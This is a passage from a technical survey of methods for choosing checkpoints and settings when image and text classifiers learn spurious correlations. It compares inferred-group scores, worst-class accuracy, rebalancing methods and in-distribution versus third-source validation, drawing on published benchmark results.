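*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2024) uses EIIL's environments to select settings for last-layer retraining. Its method, EVaLS, starts with an ordinary trained network and splits the holdout in half. It takes the $k$ highest-loss and $k$ lowest-loss examples in each class from one half and refits the last layer on them. EIIL divides the other half into two environments based on the network's predictions, and EVaLS splits these further by label. It then chooses $k$ and the other settings to maximize the lowest accuracy among the resulting groups.

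This score is useful only if the two environments in each pair contain different shares of minority examples. On the datasets with spurious correlations, the shares differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points within a class. They differed by only 0.8 points in the smaller class of CivilComments, and by 1.1 and 1.9 points in two of MultiNLI's classes. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore consider both text datasets outside the method's scope. They argue that the attributes in these datasets are less predictive of the label, so the network's final layers encode little information about them.

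Inferred groups can work better than true group labels that leave out a shortcut. In another experiment, each input combined an object photograph with a coloured image of a digit or piece of clothing. The class depended on the object, while the colour of the second image and whether it showed a digit or clothing were both shortcuts. Selecting with true labels for only the digit-or-clothing shortcut gave lower worst-group accuracy than selecting with EVaLS's inferred environments, because those labels contained no information about colour.

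### Guessing from what the images contain

A developer can also look for possible shortcuts in the images themselves. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, use a vision-language model to write a short caption for every image. Software extracts the nouns and adjectives and discards rare ones, leaving a set $A$ of attributes. The selection score, called pseudo unbiased accuracy, is

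$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \text{accuracy on holdout images with attribute } a.$$

On Waterbirds, the attributes most strongly linked to the network's mistakes and successes included "pond", "beach" and "forest". However, pseudo unbiased accuracy averages over attributes, not over combinations of attribute and label. In a holdout with the Waterbirds training proportions and only two attributes, land and water, a classifier that uses only the background would be right on 98.4% of land images and 85.2% of water images. Its pseudo unbiased accuracy would be 91.8%, although its group-balanced accuracy would be 50%. The exchange rate falls only from 19 to about 11.

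Captions also miss attributes people wouldn't mention, such as a scanner's magnetic field strength. Zheng and colleagues note that captions typically leave out size and orientation, and the researchers alter the training images to reduce biases related to those attributes.

*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents CoBalT, a method that finds visual concepts without captions. A self-supervised network divides each image into a few regions and groups similar regions from different images into concepts, such as water or trees. Training then draws examples with rare concepts more often and balances the classes within each concept. For early stopping, every combination of concept and label counts as a group. The researchers compared stopping by worst-group accuracy on these inferred groups, worst-group accuracy on the true groups,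 and average accuracy.

CelebA is the best dataset for comparing the selection scores because its official holdout is in-distribution. The table gives worst-group test accuracy on CelebA. LBC is Zheng and colleagues' training method, which repeatedly rebalances the data using attributes from captions.

| Method | Selected with true group labels | Selected without them | Score used without them |
|---|---|---|---|
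| LfF | 77.2% | 24.4% | average accuracy |
| CVaR DRO | 64.4% | 36.1% | average accuracy |
| JTT | 81.1% | 40.6% | average accuracy |
| CoBalT | 88.0% | 81.1% | average accuracy |
| CoBalT | 88.0% | 89.2% | worst inferred group |
| EVaLS | 84.6% | 85.3% | worst inferred environment |
| LBC | 87.4% | 81.2% | pseudo unbiased accuracy |

CoBalT and EVaLS showed no measurable loss when inferred groups replaced the true ones, while LBC lost about 6 points. The CoBalT comparison is especially relevant to early stopping because only the stopping criterion changed. CoBalT lost 7 to 8 points when stopped by average accuracy, much less than LfF, CVaR DRO and JTT lost, so a training method that is less prone to shortcuts may also be less sensitive to a poor selection score.

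On Waterbirds, CoBalT reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy whether early stopping used average accuracy or the true groups, and 89.0% when it used inferred groups. This is expected because average accuracy on the official Waterbirds holdout is already an unbiased score. Good Waterbirds results are therefore weak evidence of how well a method infers groups.

CoBalT works best when the core and spurious features occupy different parts of the image. On coloured digits, where colour and shape share the same pixels, stopping by inferred groups gave 73.5%, compared with 79.0% when stopping by true groups and 74.5% when stopping by average accuracy.

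### Worst-class accuracy

The simplest substitute, which needs no guesses, is to compute accuracy separately for each class and keep the checkpoint whose lowest class accuracy is highest. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Change is Hard*, using a benchmark of 20 training methods. They recorded validation scores throughout each run, applied different stopping criteria to the same run, and compared the chosen checkpoints with the one that had the best worst-group accuracy. This isolates how much worst-group accuracy is lost by stopping at the wrong time, which neither Liu and colleagues nor Idrissi and colleagues measured.

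The table shows how many points of worst-group test accuracy are lost, averaged over many methods. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR contain chest X-rays, MIMICNotes contains clinical notes used to predict deaths, and MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs.

| Dataset | Worst-class accuracy | Class-balanced accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 5.0 | 4.4 | 18.6 |
| CheXpert | 0.4 | 1.3 | 30.9 |
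| CivilComments | 3.2 | 3.5 | 13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| MIMICNotes | 0.1 | 2.3 | 19.9 |
| MetaShift | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 2.7 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy works well when the worst group belongs to a rare class that the model predicts too seldom. In CelebA, only about 15% of people are blond, so an ordinary model tends to predict "not blond" and is least accurate on blond men. Suppose a later checkpoint predicts "blond" more readily, gaining 10 points of accuracy on both blond women and blond men but losing 3 points on everyone else. Average accuracy falls by about 1 point, while accuracy on the blond class rises by 10. Selecting by worst-class accuracy therefore picks the later checkpoint, which is also better for blond men.

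Accuracy on the blond class can still hide a problem that affects only blond men, since they make up 6% of the class. A one-point loss on blond women cancels a gain of nearly 16 points on blond men.

An in-distribution version of the Waterbirds holdout would be a much harder case. A classifier that used only the background would have a worst-class accuracy of 95%, because within each class a point of accuracy on the majority group would still count 19 times as much as a point on the minority group. The official Waterbirds holdout does not have this problem, but it was not among the six datasets in the table.

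Other evidence suggests that class-based scores don't always work this well. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, selection by label-balanced accuracy lost 11.9 points on CelebA, compared with 4.4 in the table above, but the score was used to choose training settings as well as stopping times. *Change is Hard* also reports results for models whose settings were chosen by worst-class accuracy. On CelebA, JTT reached only 48.3%, compared with 57.6% for ordinary training and 74.1% for sampling equally from both classes. Worst-class accuracy may therefore be good enough for deciding when to stop, but not for tuning a method like JTT.

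### Rebalancing the training data instead

Some methods try to make selection less important by using inferred groups to build a more balanced training set. TAB, by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, has no settings of its own to tune. It works as follows:

1. Train a helper network and record its loss on every training example after each epoch.
2. Within each class, use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the examples into two clusters by their whole loss histories.
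3. Repeat examples from the smaller cluster until both are the same size.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the enlarged set.

JTT requires choosing the epoch at which the helper's mistakes are most informative, and using the whole history avoids this choice. The smaller clusters contained about 41% of the minority examples in both Waterbirds and CelebA. Repeating them raised the minority's share of the training data from 5% to 66% on Waterbirds, but only from 0.8% to 9.4% on CelebA.

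TAB reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 44.9% for ordinary training. On CelebA, where the researchers used 15% of the training data, TAB reached 40.0%, versus 34.8% for ordinary training. Group DRO with true training labels reached 68.5% and 85.7%, so TAB closed nearly half the gap on Waterbirds but only a tenth of it on CelebA.

TAB still leaves the problem of choosing a checkpoint. The helper network stops according to training accuracy, but the final network stops according to average validation accuracy, which carries the same risks as in ordinary training.

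Kumar's perturbation test, published in August 2026, also avoids choosing an epoch for the helper, because it looks for training examples that a converged network has fitted individually. The method blurs each image enough to remove fine detail and splits each class by whether the prediction changes. It then retrains, sampling all the resulting groups equally often.

On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Only 169 of the 462 images it flagged came from the minority groups, but retraining still raised worst-group accuracy to 80.8%, closing more than four fifths of the gap between the ordinary network and one trained with the true groups. All three networks trained for the same number of epochs.

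These figures come from one dataset and one random seed. Kumar did not test other blur strengths or compare the method with other ways of inferring groups under the same conditions. The method also may not work for labelling a holdout, because the network has not fitted those images individually, and a prediction that changes under blurring may only mean that the bird is hard to see.

### When errors do not reveal the spurious attribute

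Most of these methods assume that a biased model's errors come mainly from the shortcut. This becomes less true when the model has also learned the core feature. Qiu and colleagues showed that networks sometimes learn both features at once, so there may be no early checkpoint that relies on the shortcut alone.

For example, if the ordinary Waterbirds model of Liu and colleagues served as the biased classifier on data with the training proportions, it would misclassify only about 27% of the minority examples. Most of the landbirds it got wrong would be on water, as intended, but so would 72% of the waterbirds it got wrong, which are majority examples that are difficult for some other reason. The inferred groups would then measure both how well a checkpoint handles difficult birds and how much it relies on the background.

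Label noise creates a different problem, because a mislabelled majority example looks like a minority example. Suppose there are two equally common labels, the majority groups make up 95% of the holdout, and a biased classifier follows the shortcut perfectly. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the classifier disagrees with the recorded label on 14% of the holdout. Correctly labelled minority examples account for only 4.5 of those 14 percentage points, and mislabelled majority examples account for the other 9.5.

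A checkpoint is scored as right on a mislabelled example when it is actually wrong. If its true accuracies are $A_{\text{maj}}$ and $A_{\text{min}}$, its score on the guessed minority is therefore

$$0.32\,A_{\text{min}} + 0.68\,(1 - A_{\text{maj}}).$$

A checkpoint with 99% majority and 70% minority accuracy scores 23% on the inferred minority, while one with 80% and 60% scores 33%. Selecting by the worst inferred group would keep the second checkpoint, even though it is worse on both true groups. The mean over the inferred groups still ranks the two correctly, at 60.9% and 56.3%, but shrinks the true difference of 14.5 points to less than 5. A balanced average is therefore safer than the worst inferred group when the group labels are noisy.

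Arefin and colleagues also warn that methods based on a first model's errors can fail when examples are noisy, but they cite earlier work for this and don't test it. Noise doesn't always make selection fail, since TEV worked with SCILL's groups on digits when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

Without outside knowledge, no method can determine which of two predictive features is spurious. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that inferring groups requires such knowledge. In practice, the methods assume that whatever the biased model learned is the shortcut. If that model learned the core feature instead, a selection score based on its errors can penalise the right checkpoints. A developer can check for this by inspecting a few dozen examples from each guessed group. If a suspected attribute, such as the background, is no more common among the errors than among correctly classified examples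 with the same label, the guessed groups have not isolated that attribute.

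## When an in-distribution holdout is good enough

Developers can use an ordinary holdout to choose the right checkpoint when the model's future data have the same correlations as the training data, and often when they differ in other ways. This matters because unbiased holdouts are expensive and the substitutes for group labels can be misleading.

### When the correlation persists in use

Suppose people use a bird-recognition app mostly where the birds live. In their photographs, bird type and background will be correlated much as they are in the training data. If group $g$ makes up a share $d_g$ of these photographs, the app's accuracy in use is $\sum_g d_g A_g$, the usual average with $d_g$ in place of the holdout share $q_g$. When $d_g = q_g$ for every group, average accuracy on an in-distribution holdout estimates the app's accuracy in use, which is what the developer wants to maximise.

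Choosing a checkpoint by its balanced score then lowers accuracy. In the invented run with three checkpoints, a developer using the balanced holdout would select epoch 10, which would be right on 95.65% of such photographs, while epoch 30 would be right on 97.28%. The loss can be larger when the core feature is noisy. In the earlier example with a 95% reliable attribute and an 85% reliable core feature, a developer who insists on the core feature loses 10 points of accuracy for as long as the correlation lasts.

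An in-distribution holdout can still rank epochs correctly when the group shares in use differ somewhat from those in training. Epochs 10 and 30 perform equally well when the majority's share is about 86%, as calculated earlier, so the holdout ranks them wrongly only if this value lies between the majority's share in training and its share in use. If the majority's share falls from 95% in training to 90% in use, epoch 30, the in-distribution choice, is still right, but it is wrong if the share falls to 80%.

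A developer who is unsure of the majority's future share can apply the same threshold to its expected value, because accuracy is linear in that share. If the share will either stay at 95% or fall to 50% because the correlation disappears, epoch 10 has the higher expected accuracy once the probability of disappearance exceeds about 21%. A developer who cares more about avoiding a bad outcome than about expected accuracy should switch to epoch 10 at a lower probability.

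This argument also assumes that every mistake matters equally. If the minority consists of patients with a particular disease, a hospital may reasonably accept lower average accuracy to serve them better, even if the correlation never changes.

### Accuracy on the line

Data in use nearly always differ from the training data somehow, and in-distribution accuracy often remains a good guide. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They tested the models on new data from the training source and on data from a different one. On many pairs of datasets, the two accuracies followed a simple relationship:

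$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{out}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{in}}) + b.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Models could lose a lot of accuracy on the new source, but when $a$ was positive, a model that did better on one source also did better on the other.

The fit was very close for CIFAR-10 and a newly collected version of its test set ($R^2 = 0.997$), and for satellite images from later years ($R^2 = 0.984$). It was looser for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, where $R^2$ was 0.881 for pretrained models and 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

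Miller and colleagues tested networks after every epoch and found that, on CIFAR-10, the checkpoints stayed on the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy throughout training ($R^2 = 0.99$). Four other shifts, including the satellite images, gave similar results. Under such a shift, the checkpoint with the best in-distribution accuracy is also close to the best one for the new source. However, the high $R^2$ covers everything from barely trained to fully trained networks, so it does not guarantee the right order among late checkpoints that differ by a fraction of a point.

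Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of small lymph-node tissue images from several hospitals, was an exception. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on a hospital they had not trained on. The variation was still wide after averaging each model's results over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation, which means training on heavily altered copies of the images, reduced the variation but did not remove it.

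Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the regular pattern is weak evidence about spurious correlations. In their analysis, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy should not have a strong positive relation when a shift tests whether a model relies on such correlations, yet they do on most popular benchmarks. If they are right, Miller and colleagues' results support using ordinary holdouts for shifts that leave harmful correlations alone, but not for shifts that change them.

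### A larger test with pretrained networks

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) tested more kinds of shift in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They formed 172 pairs from 36 image datasets, and each pair had a training dataset and a different dataset for the same task. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine pretrained architectures, varying the learning rate, number of epochs, data augmentation and amount of training data. They updated the whole network in some runs and only its last layer in others.

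Accuracy on the second dataset rose linearly with in-distribution accuracy on only some of the pairs. On others, models with nearly the same in-distribution accuracy, often close to 100%, had very different accuracy on the second dataset. Some pairs showed no relation, and on some every model failed on the second dataset. Wenzel and colleagues never saw accuracy on the second dataset fall systematically as in-distribution accuracy rose. They concluded that maximising in-distribution accuracy remains a good strategy, even though it can't separate models that all score close to 100%.

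Among measurements that need only in-distribution data, ordinary classification error best predicted a model's error on the second dataset. The others included log-likelihood, how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and resistance to deliberately altered images. When the researchers predicted out-of-distribution accuracy from in-distribution accuracy, most of these other measurements explained very little of the remaining differences.

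When a task had several out-of-distribution datasets, average accuracy on all but one predicted accuracy on the remaining one better than in-distribution error did, and added information that in-distribution error lacked. Wenzel and colleagues call selecting models this way the most reliable procedure they tested.

The study is strong evidence about choosing between finished models but weaker evidence about choosing an epoch. The researchers used only four combinations of learning rate and training length, which they chose in a preliminary search to include the best-performing models. Networks with somewhat lower in-distribution accuracy but greater robustness could therefore be missing from the comparison.

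### Inverse relations within a single run

Teney and colleagues looked for such networks on Camelyon17, which Wenzel and colleagues had also used. They started from ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with the same design but different random seeds. For each network, they refitted only the last layer, using ten further seeds and between one and ten epochs, to get 1,000 classifiers. They trained another 24,000 in sets of 24, with a penalty that pushed those in each set to rely on different features.

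For nearly all of the ten networks, changing the number of epochs moved in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the new hospital in opposite directions, though the differences in in-distribution accuracy were small. The penalty produced a wider range of classifiers and a clearer pattern: accuracy on the new hospital rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point and then fell.

Teney and colleagues then showed how an earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues could have missed this. They plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks together. The falling trends disappeared and left the vertical pattern that the earlier study had reported, because differences between networks hid the differences between epochs of the same network.

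Selecting models by in-distribution accuracy hides the pattern in a similar way, because the selected models all have almost the same score. Teney and colleagues give the example of a benchmark whose creators tuned every method for in-distribution accuracy. The creators reported no correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but they could hardly have found one because all methods scored 98% to 99% in-distribution.

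Teney and colleagues repeated the search on five other datasets, training standard networks with ordinary methods and plotting every epoch. Four of the five showed some inverse relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. On Waterbirds and on WildTime-arXiv, a dataset that tests models on data from a later period, the best epochs for in-distribution accuracy clearly differed from the best epochs for out-of-distribution accuracy. The researchers conclude that in-distribution validation is poorly suited to early stopping in these cases.

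Camelyon17 and WildTime-arXiv are better evidence than Waterbirds that the problem occurs without being deliberately built into the data. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often it occurs. Miller and colleagues also examined every epoch and found no such reversal in their five shifts, so the choice of models can't explain the whole disagreement, and the data must matter too.

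### Wrong labels and hidden subsets

Label noise is one property of the data that can reverse the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Colored MNIST until the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. They then tested the networks on correctly labelled images with a weaker link between colour and digit. The two accuracies rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were.

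They found the same in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, where they had linked the label to the geographic region and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. The relation was negative among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, and positive, though weaker than with clean labels, among those that early stopping, stronger regularisation or a narrower network kept from doing so. Early stopping can thus help keep a run in the range where the in-distribution score is useful.

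In a simulation with a linear model, Sanyal and colleagues found that enlarging a noisy training set raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. In their image experiments, a spurious correlation without label noise was not enough to reverse the usual positive relation between the two accuracies, but Teney and colleagues saw a reversal on Waterbirds, whose labels are clean.

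In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can also be negatively correlated on a large group of examples even when they are positively correlated overall. To find such groups, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, train hundreds or thousands of models and record which out-of-distribution examples each one gets right. They then search for a subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse, and check it on models that the search did not use.

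The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Out-of-distribution data | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs of objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
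| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects in different artistic styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays but −0.60 on a subset with 77% of the images. Accuracy on the remaining images must have risen steeply enough to outweigh the losses on this subset. Models that improved overall did worse on some patients, including those with pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs).

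The search picks examples that produce a negative correlation, so the size of a subset does not show how many patients a shortcut harms. Still, chance or difficulty can't easily explain the negative correlation, because random subsets kept the strong positive correlation and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. Vision-language models that were not trained on the task showed positive correlations on the selected image subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. This fits the idea that the other models had learned something harmful from the training data, although the vision-language models may have already seen some of these public images.

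If a new hospital's patients resemble the whole X-ray dataset, the model chosen on in-distribution validation data should still have good average accuracy there. A hospital with many more patients like those in the subset could get better results from a model that scored lower on that data.

### Validation data from a third source

A developer may have data from a source that matches neither the training data nor the place of use. For example, a team with records from four hospitals could train on three, choose a checkpoint on the fourth, and deploy the model at a fifth. Besides selecting on an in-distribution holdout or on data from the hidden test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested a version of this approach in DomainBed, their software for testing models on unfamiliar environments. For each combination of settings, they trained several models, each with a different training environment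 left out, and scored each model on the environment it had missed. They then chose the settings with the best average score and trained a final model on all the training environments.

The leave-one-out rule never scores the final model's checkpoints. At best it gives a number of epochs to reuse in the final run, which has more training data and may need a different stopping time.

The test-environment rule is meant as a reference point, since a developer would not normally have data from the test environment. It bans early stopping, which limits each method to 20 evaluations, one per combination of settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that without some limit, a researcher could train on the test environment's data, which would make the result meaningless.

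Colored MNIST shows how much can depend on the environments available for selection. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training on each hidden environment. Its second column gives the average rate at which colour matches the label in the other two environments.

| Colour matches label in hidden environment | In the other two | Training environments | Leave one out | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
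| 90% | 45% | 72.7% | 46.0% | 72.3% |
| 80% | 50% | 73.2% | 46.6% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 85% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |

The in-distribution holdout works almost perfectly in the first two rows, where 75% is the most a model can score from the digit's shape. In these rows, one training environment has the usual colour correlation and the other has it reversed, so the two correlations almost cancel and the pooled holdout is close to unbiased. In the last row, both training environments link colour to the label in the same direction, and the chosen model fails completely when the link reverses.

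Leaving one environment out fails in all three rows. When the 90% environment is held out, for instance, each candidate trains on a single environment and is scored on one where the link between colour and label is reversed. A model that has learned colour then scores only 10% to 20%, below the 50% of a model that has learned nothing. The rule therefore probably favours settings under which the model barely learns, which would explain the final accuracies just below 50%.

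The last row also shows why unlimited early stopping on a reversed environment would be misleading. An untrained network would score about 50%, compared with 30.0% for the best finished model, so the rule could select a checkpoint that recognises neither colour nor shape. Nearly all of the gain from test-environment selection for Arjovsky and colleagues' method also came from the reversed environment, where its accuracy rose from 10.1% to 65.2%.

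Leaving one environment out did not help on the other six datasets either. Ordinary training averaged 68.7% accuracy with the leave-one-out rule, 69.5% with the training-environment rule and 70.7% with the test-environment rule. Most of the gain from test-environment selection came from Terra Incognita, where accuracy rose from 47.2% to 52.7%.

These results seem to conflict with Wenzel and colleagues' finding that data from a third source predict robustness best, but the two studies obtained those data differently. Wenzel and colleagues trained each model on one dataset, so evaluating it on the others took no data away from training. The leave-one-out rule removes an environment from training to score the model on it, then applies the chosen settings to a different model. Third-source data are more attractive when the developer would not have trained on them.

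One unfamiliar source can also represent another poorly. The version of Camelyon17 in WILDS, a collection of real-world benchmarks, has two hospitals that contribute no training data. The subsets in the table above made up 27% of the images from one hospital and 41% from the other. A developer who chose a checkpoint using images from the first hospital could miss part of the problem at the second.

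### A clinical test with an intermediate correlation

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) used third-source validation in experiments with chest X-rays and intensive-care records. They set the spurious correlation in the validation environment to a level between those in the training and test environments, to imitate a developer who has limited data from somewhere closer to the place of use.

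In one experiment, each patient's record included an added false clue, a copy of the correct label that was wrong at a chosen rate. The three training environments had error rates spaced 10 points apart, averaging 10%, 30% or 50%. The clue was wrong in 90% of test cases and 50% of validation cases. At 50% the clue carries no information about the label, so the validation environment was unbiased with respect to the clue, though it still differed from the training data in other ways.

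A calculation with two simple models shows which would score higher on each holdout. One model predicts from the spurious feature alone, and the other ignores that feature and is right 75% of the time everywhere.

| Average error rate of the clue in training | Clue model, training environments | Clue model, validation environment | Clue model, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
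| 30% | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The clue model does better on the in-distribution holdout only in the first row, where the clue is more reliable than the other model. In the validation environment, the other model does better in every row. Trained networks would combine the clue with the medical data, so the change would be less abrupt, but the strength of a spurious correlation still matters mainly relative to how well the core features predict the label.

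Zhang and colleagues found that methods designed for unfamiliar environments did only slightly better than ordinary training, and only when the spurious correlation was strong. On the unmodified X-ray data, these methods did not consistently do better.

### Judging a particular case

The type of shift is the most useful thing to know. *OoD-Bench: Quantifying and Understanding Two Dimensions of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) separates two kinds of shift and finds that training methods that help with one can have limitations on the other. Roughly, the first kind occurs when new kinds of examples appear. New lighting or a new artistic style mostly belongs here, and in-distribution accuracy has a good record on such shifts. The second kind occurs when the link between an attribute and the label changes, as when a colour code is reversed.

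Real cases are not always easy to classify. In-distribution accuracy was a poor guide on Camelyon17, even though its hospitals differ largely in how they stain and photograph tissue, which sounds like a harmless change in appearance. A developer with even a modest dataset from a third source can check by plotting accuracy on it against in-distribution accuracy for every epoch of a single run. If the two rise together, an ordinary holdout is probably adequate for that kind of shift. If third-source accuracy peaks much earlier, the run shows the pattern that Teney and colleagues describe, which pooling several runs in one plot can hide.

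When the concern is a known attribute, a small labelled sample from deployment can be enough to decide whether to keep the in-distribution holdout. If the attribute matches the label in 90% of deployment cases, a random sample of 100 estimates that match rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points, enough to distinguish a rate that has stayed near 95% from one that has dropped to 80%. Measuring accuracy on the minority of cases where the attribute and label disagree would take far more data. If the match rate is close to the one in training and the goal is average accuracy, the developer can keep the holdout without knowing any group's accuracy, and repeat the count when the model's users or surroundings change.
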